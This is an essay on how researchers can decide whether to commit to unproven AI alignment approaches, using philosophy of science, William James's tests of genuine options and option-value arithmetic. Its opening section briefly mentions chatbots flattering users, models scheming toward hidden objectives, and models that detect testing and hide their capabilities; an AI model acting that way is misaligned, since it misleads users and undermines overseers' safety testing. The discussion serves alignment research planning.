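# How to Decide Whether to Commit to an Unproven AI Alignment Approach

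## What it means to commit before the evidence is in

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe how a system can get better at reaching the goals people set for it without getting better at doing what those people want. For example, a chatbot trained to win its users' approval may flatter their opinions. Researchers still know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have, so most use a definition that covers only behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

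Nobody has solved the problem in general, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it as an open one. Researchers have a large number of approaches instead, each resting on a guess about what a solution would look like. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue by the group Arb Research, covers dozens. Five of the better-known ones are:

- Scalable oversight: find ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, for instance by having two systems debate each other in front of a human judge.
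- Interpretability: examine a model's internal workings to find out what it computes and why.
- Model constitutions: write down values and rules in ordinary language and train a model to follow them.
- Weak-to-strong generalization: let a weaker model supervise a stronger one, and study whether the stronger one still learns the intended behaviour.
- Agent foundations: work out the mathematics and philosophy of agency and decision-making on which a plan for very powerful systems might rest.

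The catalogue is a guide to what people work on and little more. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry, and a commenter from one listed group said the titles credited to that group appeared to be made up.

A large laboratory can work on several alignment approaches at once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan, combines better oversight, training that holds up in unfamiliar conditions, monitoring and interpretability. A single researcher or a small team usually has to commit, which means putting most of their effort into one approach for long enough that they give up the others. They have to do this while the approach is still unproven, meaning that nobody has shown whether it works on the systems it is meant for.

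### Why decisive evidence is scarce

Many alignment approaches target systems more capable than any that researchers can now test with confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this problem is hard to avoid. Researchers want to know whether a deployed system would misbehave when it had the power to do serious harm, but no one can safely create that situation to find out. They therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, small models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal states. Someone then has to judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts the deployed system's behaviour, and there is no agreed standard for that judgement.

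Researchers in other sciences can tolerate poor judgement because later work corrects it. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop it. In alignment, researchers might not discover a mistake until a misaligned system has been deployed. Bowkis and colleagues add that researchers can reliably test their techniques only on models weaker than humans. Misbehaviour in such models is often easy to catch because their written reasoning tends to reveal their intentions. The techniques may not work on models whose intentions are harder to detect.

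More studies help less than one would hope. Suppose ten papers each find that a model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* treats this as a practical obstacle to safety testing, since such a model may hide what it can do or how it would behave.

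Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an evidence-of-absence problem because researchers have to show that something will not happen. A 99.9% pass rate is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Part of the shortage of evidence comes from the field's own habits. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external stress test of its central claim. This is weak evidence, since one person coded only ten papers and the statistical interval for the share of papers citing such checks extends to about 28%. But researchers could do more of these checks without waiting for better models.

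Some evidence is already available, but it is limited. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much independent evaluation it takes to get rigorous evidence about a stated set of requirements, but leave open whether those requirements capture what people want. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports measurable gains on ten known failures, but only on evaluations that stand in for behaviour in deployment, and it doesn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training. The reliability of current techniques is uncertain even in the near future. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators ask laboratory staff whether these techniques will stay reliable for three, six and twelve months, but someone starting a two-year programme has to look further ahead.

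### Believing, accepting and pursuing

Most researchers could not start work if they had to wait for decisive evidence. Philosophers of science had already faced this problem, because a new theory nearly always has less support than the one it challenges. In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, which the evidence may not yet warrant, while pursuing it means judging that it deserves further work. According to Nyrup's thesis, which traces the history of the idea, Laudan was responding to some philosophers' argument that science is irrational because scientists take up poorly supported theories and sometimes work with incompatible ones. The distinction answers most of this charge, since a scientist can accept the established theory while pursuing its rival.

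*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) starts from Peter Achinstein's 1990 definition of pursuit. To pursue a hypothesis is to work it out by stating it precisely, relating it to other hypotheses, applying it to new areas, drawing consequences from it and testing them. Achinstein leaves out "taking some epistemic stand with respect to it", so a person can pursue a hypothesis without believing it, thinking it probable, or thinking it more probable than before.

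The usual example is the bacterial theory of peptic ulcers. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, recalls that in 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. Treatments based on that theory worked reasonably well, and a landmark study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robert Warren still pursued the theory that bacteria cause many ulcers, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it. Fleisher argues that they were right to pursue it even though the evidence then favoured the acid theory. Whitt (1990), in *Theory Pursuit*, gives an older example: for much of the nineteenth century, many chemists used and developed John Dalton's atomic theory without accepting it. These examples show that it can be reasonable to pursue a theory without accepting it, but they don't show how often doing so succeeds, because both theories were eventually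 accepted and people rarely tell such stories about theories that failed.

A researcher can commit to an idea without believing it. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher imagines Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Like most of her colleagues, she thinks, on balance, that the colours warn off predators. But few people are working on the rival idea that the moths use them to signal to one another, so she builds her research around it and defends it in print. Away from work, she admits that she does not believe it. Fleisher holds that it is irrational to believe a theory one thinks is more likely false than true, but not necessarily irrational to champion it.

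People can also accept a theory without believing it. An engineer who knows that physicists have replaced Newtonian mechanics still uses it to design bridges because it is reliable enough for that purpose. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose work Nyrup discusses, reserved a separate sense of "acceptance" for this practical trust, where the aim is reliability rather than the growth of science. This sense matters most in alignment, where accepting an approach means treating it as established enough to rely on.

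So a researcher can, without contradiction, give AI debate a one-in-ten chance of working, spend two years on it, and object if a company proposes to trust it. Evidence still matters when deciding what to pursue. Duerr and Fischer point out that early results can be a good reason to carry on, as can other signs of promise, such as how easy the idea is to test. Ellie also publicly asserts claims she privately doubts. That matters little in research on moths, but a developer who heard an alignment researcher do the same might mistake the advocacy for a finding and build on it.

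### Who decides, and what they commit to

Research money and time are limited, so someone has to choose which approaches to pursue. *What Should We Do in Science?* lists funding agencies, other decision-makers and individual scientists among those who choose, and notes that a new programme can't have had much success before someone develops it. In alignment, the deciders are mostly researchers, team leads and funders. A researcher commits years of their own career, and if they divide that time too much, they won't have enough for any one approach. A team lead commits other people's time as well as their own, but can put one person on a side project. A funder commits money, and can back two approaches that contradict each other. Duerr and Fischer suggest that deciders may hope for different gains and risk different losses, so the same approach can be a good choice for a funder and a poor one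 for a newcomer. None of them should put much trust in a first impression, since people make systematic errors when judging which research directions are worth pursuing, according to Bowkis and colleagues.

The word "commit" also covers very different undertakings. A pilot takes weeks or a few months and shows whether there is anything to work on. A multi-year programme takes up most of a team's time and shapes whom it hires and what its members learn, and the team cannot recover those years if it stops. Reliance means deploying a system, or giving it more freedom, on the basis of the approach. Pilots and programmes are forms of pursuit, but reliance is acceptance, and a mistaken decision to rely on an approach may harm people who had no part in it.

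Navaie argues that the evidence behind a safety claim should be more stringent when the possible failures are more severe and harder to undo. The principle comes from fields such as commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, though Navaie grants that alignment lacks the data to set any such figure. The principle suits decisions to rely on an approach, but holding a three-month pilot to the same standard would block the work that could produce the evidence.

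Researchers can pursue an approach for years without laboratories relying on it, as appears to be the case with scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) dates the main scalable oversight proposals, including debate, to 2018 and reports that researchers are still developing them. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production. Laboratories do not publish everything they do, so an undocumented case is possible.

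### A team with 24 months

In a simple example with invented numbers, a team has 24 months and, for now, must spend them all on one of two approaches. A unit is any fixed amount of progress on alignment. Approach A has a 10% chance of being sound, meaning that it would work on the systems it is for. If it is sound and the team pursues it for all 24 months, the result is worth 100 units. Approach B is modest work that is certain to yield 0.25 units a month, or 6 units in all.

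The 10% is a degree of confidence, not a frequency, because nobody has a long record of similar approaches in which to count successes. The team can combine it with the payoffs by calculating an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 for A and 6 for B.

| Choice | If A is sound (10%) | If A is unsound (90%) | Expected value |
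|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months on A | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 24 months on B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

By this measure A is the better choice, even though the team thinks it has only a 10% chance of being sound. The team would be pursuing A without believing that it is sound, and letting anyone rely on it at those odds would be reckless.

Even if salaries and computing cost the same either way, each choice has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative the team gives up. If the team picks A, it gives up 6 sure units, a quarter of a unit for every month. If it picks B, it gives up an expected 10. In 1903, in a passage that Nyrup quotes, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce pointed out that testing a hypothesis uses up time, energy and money, and with them the "ideas which might have been had" by using those resources differently.

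The expected value of 10 is an average over many such gambles, and any one team will end up with either 100 or nothing. If a hundred teams each took a different gamble like A, about ten would succeed, for some 1,000 units in total, against 600 if they had all chosen B. A funder who backs many teams can hope for something like that average, but a researcher with one career will most likely get zero. That should count less against A for a researcher who cares only about progress in the field than for one who also needs results to show the next employer.

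The example also simplifies by treating B as certain, which real research never is, and a failed A as worthless. Duerr and Fischer note that failed ideas can leave useful techniques behind. The answer also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If A's chance of success were 5% instead of 10%, A would be worth 5 units and B would be the better choice.

The team therefore has several other questions to settle, in order, before it acts on the arithmetic. It should first ask whether it has to choose yet. William James's idea of a genuine option, a choice that is live, forced and momentous, can help it answer. If it can wait, it needs to know what it would lose by waiting and what it might learn in the meantime. It can then compare A with the alternatives on whatever signs of promise they offer, and decide how probable success must be to justify the commitment. Next, it should decide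 which tests to run and which failures should end the work. It can partly check those answers against the history of earlier alignment bets. The team should also look at what others in the field are doing, since the hundredth group to work on an approach adds less than the second group does.

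## Is the choice forced? William James's three tests

A team considering two approaches may not have to choose between them yet. If it can easily keep both open until it knows more, much of the difficulty goes away. The American philosopher and psychologist William James worked out a way to tell when a choice cannot wait. It was part of his argument about when people may make up their minds without enough evidence, written in answer to someone who thought they never may.

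### Clifford's rule

James was arguing against W. K. Clifford, an English mathematician. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) imagines a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner suspects that the ship is not seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself how many storms it has survived, and sincerely comes to believe that it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford's general rule is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

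Someone might object that the owner's fault lay in what he did, not what he believed, since he could have believed in the ship and still had her inspected. Clifford agrees that he should have, but argues that anyone who holds a strong belief on one side of a question, or even wishes to hold one, will investigate it less fairly than someone in real doubt. This is uncomfortable for alignment researchers, who usually test their own approaches.

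Clifford's rule allows more research than its wording suggests. He says that people often have a duty to "act upon probabilities" when the evidence does not yet justify belief, because by acting and watching the results they get evidence that may justify belief later. This is close to what Laudan called pursuit a century afterwards. A strict follower of Clifford could run a pilot, or even a two-year programme, as long as they did not believe in the approach before the evidence justified it.

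### James's reply

James wrote *The Will to Believe* (1896) to defend religious faith against Clifford, but he built the defence on general definitions. A hypothesis is anything someone may propose for belief, and an option is a decision between two hypotheses. James calls an option "genuine" when it is live, forced and momentous.

A hypothesis is live if it strikes the person considering it as a real possibility. The same hypothesis can be live for one person and dead for another, and James measures how live it is by each person's willingness to act on it. An option is live only if both of its hypotheses are. James thought a choice between theosophy and Islam would probably be dead for his American audience, who were unlikely to take up either, while a choice between agnosticism and Christianity would be live because of how they had grown up.

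An option is forced when a person cannot avoid choosing. "Either accept this truth or go without it" is forced, because a person who puts off the decision goes without the truth in the meantime. Going out with or without an umbrella is not forced, because one can stay at home. "Either love me or hate me" isn't forced either, because one can be indifferent.

James's example of a momentous option is an invitation from the polar explorer Fridtjof Nansen to join an expedition to the North Pole. The invitation would probably never come again, and someone who turned it down would lose the prize "as surely as if he tried and failed." An option is trivial if the opportunity is not unique, little is at stake, or the decision can be reversed if it proves unwise.

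James argues that when an option is genuine and the intellect cannot settle it, our "passional nature" may and must settle it. He uses the term to cover hopes, fears, prejudice, imitation and the pressure of one's social circle. A person who replies "Do not decide, but leave the question open" has also made a passional decision, and runs the same risk of losing the truth. James compares this person to a man who puts off proposing marriage indefinitely because he isn't sure the woman will turn out to be an angel, and who loses her as decisively as if he had married someone else.

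The phrase about the intellect adds a fourth condition. Klein (2015), in *Science, Religion, and "The Will to Believe"*, takes it to mean that people may decide without evidence only when they must choose before they could possibly gather it. Klein also thinks James was unfair to Clifford. James often writes as if Clifford wanted people to withhold belief until the evidence left no room for doubt, but a more charitable reading is that people should believe each thing as strongly as the evidence supports it. James and Clifford also disagreed about whether it is worse to miss a truth or to believe a falsehood, which affects how much evidence one should ask for.

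According to the thesis, waiting also carries risk, so no one can justify waiting on the grounds that it is risk-free. This doesn't settle which option to choose.

### What James says about science

James thought that scientists face few genuine options. A chemist may find a hypothesis live enough to spend a year testing it. If the experiments are inconclusive, he has lost his time, "no vital harm being done." Judges have to decide cases on the best evidence available, but questions about nature can nearly always wait, so the choice between believing a truth and believing a falsehood is "seldom forced." X-rays had just been discovered, and most people could get on well without a theory of them. James advises them to keep weighing the reasons on each side.

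James limits this advice to "the purely judging mind", and he remarks in passing that scientific hypotheses are hardly live "for us spectators". He treats investigators differently. He says that science would be far less advanced if individuals had not passionately wanted to confirm their own ideas, and that a person with no interest in the result makes a hopeless investigator. The best investigator combines an "eager interest in one side of the question" with an equally keen fear of being deceived. So James's exemption for science is mostly about accepting theories, and he expected the people who pursue them to have an interest in the result.

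The chemist's year was also harmless only because he could spare it. Magnus (2020), in *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism*, contrasts him with Barry Marshall, who pursued the bacterial theory of ulcers. In the early 1980s Marshall and his collaborators had found that patients with ulcers tended to carry a particular bacterium, but it might just have colonised stomachs that were already damaged. Nearly all cats carry related bacteria, yet ulcers are not rampant among them. An attempt to infect piglets had no effect. Marshall's research money was running out, and without a breakthrough he would have had to look for a job in private practice. He swallowed a vial of the bacteria and became ill, which helped show that they cause disease. Magnus concludes that Marshall's option was both forced and momentous in James's sense.

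Alignment researchers have a further reason to doubt that their questions can wait. Even a sound alignment method may be of no use if it arrives after developers have deployed the systems it was meant for. The chemist's hypothesis, by contrast, will be just as testable in ten years, and nobody is harmed in the meantime.

### Applying the tests to a research agenda

Nobody appears to have published an application of James's tests to alignment research. The application below extends them by analogy, from choices between two beliefs to choices about what to work on.

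Liveness is the easiest test to apply, because James measures it by willingness to act. If a researcher praises agent foundations but would not spend a month on it, it isn't live for them. The alternative has to be live too, so someone who would never leave interpretability has already chosen. A team lead should ask the people who would do the work, since an approach can be live for the lead but not for them.

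James observes in *The Will to Believe* that people find ideas believable largely because others around them do, and that "our faith is faith in some one else's faith." An approach may therefore seem dead to a newcomer only because nobody in their office works on it. Spending a week reading the best case for it, or trying a small problem, is a quick way to find out. The opposite mistake is to treat enthusiasm as enough to make an option live. *The 'will to believe' in science and religion* (1984) argues that, for James, an option is live only if the competing hypotheses are equally coherent and fit the data equally well. Alignment approaches rarely have enough data for such a comparison, but a researcher can at least ask whether the favourite has a worse argument behind it than its rival.

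One comment on the LessWrong post *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* proposes that an imaginary researcher with no preferences should look for neglected directions, while a real one should give weight to their own preferences because these might make them much more productive. A reply adds that the direction still has to be convincing. Hardly anyone studies the Bible for insights into alignment, but that doesn't make it a sensible direction.

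Whether the choice is forced depends first on deadlines. The post's author favours building a theory of "embedded world-models", roughly a theory of how an agent represents a world that it is part of, but concedes that the results will come too late to matter if language models have nearly reached general intelligence and need only more scale. The deadline for alignment research therefore depends on a forecast of AI progress, and two people who agree about the merits of an approach may disagree about whether they can put it off. A deadline forces the choice only if starting now would meet it and starting later would not. If an approach needs four years and the systems it is for will arrive in two, starting today gains nothing over waiting.

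Whether the choice is forced also depends on whether the team can make a partial effort, just as someone choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one can stay at home. A team might run a pilot, put one person on the second approach, or alternate between the two. But many approaches need a minimum effort to be useful. If an approach will produce nothing with fewer than three full-time people, and the team has only three, it cannot combine that approach with another.

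Teams also tend to forget that they are doing something while they deliberate. The team with 24 months to spend on either a long shot, A, or modest but certain work, B, might carry on with B while it thinks about A. If A needs all 24 months, the team has rejected A within the first month, even if it records the decision as open. If A needs only 18, the team can deliberate for six months before the delay rules A out.

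A choice is not momentous if the chance will come again or the decider can reverse the decision. Funders who hold a competition every year can usually support next year what they passed over this year, but a student choosing a doctoral topic usually can't go back to one they passed over. In "The Sentiment of Rationality", an essay in the same book, James likens the scientific rule against believing anything unverified to the rules that gamblers and insurers follow. He says it works over a long run of cases, so it suits only those who have a long run. That includes a funder who backs many teams but not a researcher with one career.

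People can make a commitment easier to reverse by deciding in advance what would end it. *My Central Alignment Priority (2 July 2023)*, another LessWrong post, lists developments that would change its author's plans. For example, a global pause that actually constrained the leading laboratories would shift the author tentatively towards the harder of two problems. Such a list makes it easier to notice when to stop, but it doesn't recover the time already spent, and a team that has hired five specialists for one approach will find the list hard to act on.

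The last condition concerns evidence. In "The Sentiment of Rationality" James describes a chemist who suspects that a wallpaper contains arsenic. He puts some of it in a bottle with hydrogen and finds out whether he is right. Other theories, such as Darwin's, may take generations to corroborate. If a test like the chemist's can settle a question about an alignment approach before the deadline, the right response is to run the test, even when the choice is forced and momentous.

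### One agenda that passes and one that fails

Two invented cases show how the tests work together. In the first, four researchers have an oversight method that developers would have to build into a model's training from the start. A laboratory offers to include it in one large training run if all four join full-time for a year. In the second, a researcher is thinking of leaving a job to spend two years developing an interpretability tool on models anyone can download.

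| Test | Oversight method in a training run | Interpretability tool on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Live | All four would take the offer, and all four would be content to continue their present project | The researcher already works on the tool at weekends, and also likes the present job |
| Forced | The laboratory wants an answer in six weeks and will take silence as a refusal; it won't accept part of the team | The researcher could give the tool one day a week, or start next year |
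| Momentous | The laboratory will fix its training method for years afterwards; the team would lose its current grant by leaving | The models will still be there; the fellowship that would pay for the work runs every year; the employer would take the researcher back |
| Evidence in time | A useful pilot would take six months | A useful pilot would take three months, and nothing prevents it |

The choice about the training-run agenda is forced. The four researchers have six weeks to accept the offer, and no new evidence will arrive in that time, so waiting for more amounts to declining. They may well be right to decline, and they should if they think the method has a 1% chance of working and their present project is going well. They should also check that the deadline is real, since the laboratory may have picked six weeks arbitrarily and the team loses little by asking for twelve.

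The interpretability agenda passes only the first test. James would call committing two years to it a "trivial" option, meaning only that the researcher can postpone or reverse the decision. The sensible course is to spend one day a week on the tool for three months and then reconsider.

The tests are about the decider's situation, not the quality of the research, so the answer can change from one month to the next. If the laboratory announced a second run for the autumn on the same terms, the choice would no longer be momentous, even though the oversight method would be as promising as before.

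### Does James license wishful thinking?

Klein quotes James's student Dickinson Miller, who wrote in 1899 that James was really defending the will to "make-believe". Koopman (2017), in *The Will, the Will to Believe, and William James*, reports that critics often take James's essay for a feeble defence of wishful thinking, and replies that James carefully limits when people may believe at will.

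The limits exclude a good deal, but they don't explain why wishes should decide the cases that remain. Klein points out that if people must choose before the evidence can arrive, they cannot have a duty to wait for it. It doesn't follow that they may go by their feelings. They could instead toss a coin, which has the advantage of being unbiased.

A researcher will probably do better work on a project they care about, which justifies choosing by preference rather than by coin toss when approaches look about equally good. But the preference is not evidence that the chosen approach is more likely to work, and it makes the researcher more likely to judge the results with the bias that Clifford feared.

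Magnus gives a more general way to separate legitimate reasons from wishes. When believing a hypothesis can't affect whether it is true, we may consider what we would gain or lose by believing it if it is true and if it is false, but not whether it would be good for it to be true. For example, the fact that it would be wonderful if AI debate worked is no reason to expect that it will, but we have a good reason to develop it because we would lose a great deal if it works and nobody has developed it.

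James restricted his claim to people who bear their own risks. In the preface to the book he says that he has defended the individual's right "to indulge his personal faith at his personal risk", and that most people need more caution and criticism, not more faith. Clifford's shipowner does not meet this condition, because he was not on the ship. *James, Clifford, and the Scientific Conscience* argues that Clifford was more sensitive than James to the consequences of belief, even though James was the pragmatist. A researcher who spends two years of their own career on an unproven approach comes fairly close to meeting James's condition, although the money is usually someone else's. A company that deploys a system because it trusts the same approach is in the shipowner's position, so it cannot use James's essay to defend its decision.

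### When commitment helps an approach succeed

James defends belief without evidence, and he also claims that believing a thing sometimes helps to make it true. His best-known example, in "The Sentiment of Rationality", is a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. He will probably make it if he is confident, but if he doubts himself he will hesitate until he is exhausted, and fall. In *The Will to Believe* James applies the idea to groups. A few robbers can loot a trainload of brave passengers because the robbers can count on one another, while each passenger expects to resist alone. If the passengers believed that everyone would rise together, they would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains.

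Magnus puts the climber's case into symbols. Let Cr(S) be the climber's confidence that he will survive, and Pr(S) the actual probability. In the purest version of the story the two are equal:

Pr(S) = Cr(S)

Whatever the climber believes will be accurate, so the evidence cannot tell him what to believe, and he may as well believe that he will live. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a gust of wind spoils even a confident leap:

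Pr(S) = 0.9 × Cr(S)

If he is certain of success, he has a 90% chance of surviving, so he has slightly overestimated his chances. The only perfectly accurate belief is that he will certainly die, and if he believes that, he will. Magnus agrees with James that he should be confident.

Research is seldom like this. Marshall's confidence got the experiments done, but, as Magnus says, it did not affect whether bacteria cause ulcers. Magnus compares a similar case to dissolving gold in aqua regia, a mixture of strong acids. Someone who believes gold will dissolve in it is more likely to try, and so to succeed, but gold is soluble in it whether or not anyone believes so. Likewise, an alignment approach succeeds only if it is sound and someone carries the work through.

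P(success) = P(sound) × P(completed, if sound)

Commitment mainly affects the second factor. A has a 10% chance of being sound. Suppose a half-hearted team would complete it 40% of the time and a committed team 90% of the time. The half-hearted team would then have a 4% chance of success and the committed team a 9% chance. This large difference is a good argument against joining a project one doesn't care about, but dedication can't raise the chance of success above 10%.

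Effort can also change the first factor when an approach's soundness depends on what people will do. For example, an oversight method might work only on models that write out their reasoning in readable form. Developers partly control whether future models do this, and a strong body of research might persuade them to keep the reasoning readable. Similarly, a scheme for reporting dangerous behaviour might be useless unless several laboratories adopt it. Each laboratory might hold back for the same reason as the passengers on the train, but a group that commits early and publicly could make the others willing to follow.

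Other facts don't depend on whether anyone commits to the approach, such as whether a conjectured theorem is true, whether an already trained model has a hidden objective, and whether honest debaters have an advantage over dishonest ones on some class of questions. James agreed that wishes should have no part in questions about such facts, and gave the future movements of the stars as an example. A researcher can usually tell the two kinds of fact apart by asking whether the fact would be the same if everyone working on the approach resigned tomorrow.

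Confidence can also produce the appearance of success. An enthusiastic team may attract money, students and citations, and may persuade a laboratory to adopt its method, even if the method is unsound. The climber finds out immediately whether his confidence was justified, but a laboratory that has adopted an alignment method may not find out for years.

### Does research need belief at all?

James defends a right to believe, but Laudan and Fleisher showed that a researcher can pursue an idea without believing it. On this view, James's dispute with Clifford is irrelevant to the researcher's choice.

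James would reply that pursuit already involves some belief. His chemist spends a year on a hypothesis and "believes in it to that extent", and elsewhere he calls faith "synonymous with working hypothesis". According to Klein, James took this from the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, for whom believing something is being ready to act on it. But people can be ready to act on an idea in one way and not in another. A researcher might work on debate, for example, but object when a company proposes to trust it. Saying that this researcher believes in debate would hide the most important difference, which is between working on debate and trusting it.

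Marshall's case shows how to observe that difference. He was recommending treatment based on the bacterial theory before he experimented on himself, so he did believe it. If he had merely thought it worth a gamble because of where he was in his career, a possibility Magnus considers, he should have given patients the same advice as his colleagues did, since his career had nothing to do with their health. His senior colleagues were unenthusiastic, and he couldn't treat ulcer patients with antibiotics until he had published. They tolerated his belief but did not let it guide treatment, which is Magnus's answer to Clifford's fear that one person's credulity will spread to everyone else.

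The objection is largely right. An alignment researcher doesn't need James to justify believing in an approach, because Clifford already allows them to act on probabilities. James's tests are still useful, and they may fit actions better than beliefs. A researcher can suspend judgement indefinitely about whether debate will work, but they still have to choose what to work on this year.

### Can any choice be made to look forced?

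James says that every dilemma "based on a complete logical disjunction" is forced. Taken literally, this makes the test worthless, because any option can be phrased as a choice between doing it and not doing it. You can avoid choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one by staying home, but "take an umbrella out or don't" covers every possibility. So does "commit to this approach today or don't," which a recruiter could say about any project.

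Klein's discussion of why James thought religious belief was a forced choice suggests that whether a choice is forced depends on the goal. An agnostic might spend years studying religions while an atheist ignores them, but if only believers are saved, neither is saved. Klein also discusses James's example of house insurance. If the goal is to be covered when a fire comes, an owner who doesn't buy insurance because they are unsure the house needs it is no better off than one who is sure it doesn't.

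Testing whether a choice about a research agenda is forced means stating the goal first and then asking whether waiting would affect it the same way as refusing. The four researchers with the oversight method want to get it into one particular training run, and for that goal waiting would have the same effect as refusing. If their goal were to contribute to alignment over a career, missing one run would be only a setback, so the choice would not be forced.

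A determined recruiter can still make any choice forced by choosing a narrow enough goal. The remedy is to apply all three tests to the same description of the choice. "Work on this approach on Monday or don't" is forced but trivial, because the approach will still be there on Tuesday. "Work on this approach at some point in your career or never" is momentous, but nobody has to settle it this week. Few choices are live, forced and momentous under a single description, as a genuine choice must be.

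Even so, the tests give yes-or-no answers to questions that are often matters of degree. You either join Nansen's expedition or miss it, but a team that starts on an approach six months late will usually lose only some of what the approach could have offered. To decide whether to wait six months, the team has to estimate how much it would lose and what it could learn in that time.

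## What waiting costs and what it buys

In the 1970s, economists studying when governments should build on wild land worked out how to weigh the drawbacks of waiting against what a decision-maker may learn by waiting.

### Where option value comes from

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered the development of natural areas whose future value is unknown. A government that preserves an area this year can still build on it next year, but it cannot restore the area after building. As Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*, their model assumes that information about the effects of development arrives over time, whatever the government does. Under that assumption, Arrow and Fisher showed that preservation has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value. The OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis defines this as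 the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Henry (1974) published a similar result the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a ring motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner might replace every uncertain quantity with its average and then pick the plan with the best total. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they assume they will act the same way whatever they learn later. The earlier comparison of approaches A and B, 10 expected units against 6, has this fault because it assumes that the team will learn nothing useful in 24 months.

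Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which is the right but not the obligation to buy at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost. A factory that is likely to make money may therefore still not be worth building yet. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already stated the rule that an investor should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information from waiting is worth.

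### News in month six

The team with 24 months is again choosing between A (a 10% chance of 100 units) and B (a sure 0.25 units a month). Suppose that another group will publish a result at the end of month 6 that settles whether A is sound, and that A's yield is proportional to the months spent on it, so 18 months on a sound A yield 75 units.

| Plan | If A is sound (10%) | If A is unsound (90%) | Expected value |
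|---|---|---|---|
| Commit irrevocably to A now | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Do B until the news, then choose | 1.5 + 75 = 76.5 | 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 | 13.05 |
| Start A now, free to switch to B | 100 | 4.5 | 14.05 |

"Irrevocably" means that the team continues with A even after learning that A is unsound, perhaps because it has signed a contract or because nobody on the team can do anything else.

Waiting is worth 3.05 units more than an irrevocable commitment. If the team did B for six months and then moved to A without any news, it would expect 1.5 + 7.5 = 9 units, one fewer than if it had started A at once. The news raises the 9 to 13.05, so it is worth 4.05. By Bernanke's rule the team should wait. Economists have used "option value" both for the 4.05 and for the 3.05 that remains after subtracting the 1 unit lost by delaying, so readers need to check which is meant. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under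 Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the 1994 concept relates to the 1974 one.

Each extra month of waiting for the result lowers the plan's value by about 0.4 units. If the result were due after about month 14, the team would do better to commit to A immediately, even if it could not reverse that decision later.

The news can also lead a team to adopt an approach it would otherwise reject. If A had only a 5% chance of being sound, 24 months on A would be worth 5 units and 24 months on B would be worth 6, so a team that could choose only once would choose B. A team that works on B for six months and then switches to A if the news is good can expect about 9.5 units.

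### When starting early keeps the choice open

The best plan in the table is to start A immediately and drop it if the news is bad. A team that can switch freely should do whatever looks best now, because it will hear the same news in month 6 whatever it has been doing. Six months on A have an expected worth of 2.5 units, compared with 1.5 for six months on B. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, a paper on the timing of investment, points out that reversible investment is the one case where economists have thought the ordinary expected-value rule good enough.

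Economists who study pollution have noticed that acting early can preserve a choice that waiting would remove. A government can reverse emissions cuts if the emissions turn out to be harmless, but it cannot bring back an ecosystem that has died. Similarly, an alignment team that waits may lose months it cannot recover.

This is clearest when an approach needs a minimum amount of time. Suppose A yields nothing unless the team works on it for at least 20 months. A team that waits for the news has only 18 months left, so it will do B whatever the news is, and waiting is worth 6 units. That is less than an irrevocable commitment to A (10) and much less than starting A with freedom to switch (still 14.05). Waiting rules out A, which makes this a forced choice in William James's sense.

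Switching from A to B always loses some value. The team has a 90% chance of having to leave A, so each unit it would lose by leaving lowers the plan's expected value by 0.9 units. In the original example, without the 20-month minimum, starting A stops being better than waiting when the loss from leaving reaches about 1.1 units, or four and a half months of work on B. The team can therefore estimate how long it would take to get everyone working on B at full speed if A failed in month 6. It should start A now if the answer is a few weeks, and wait if the answer is half a year.

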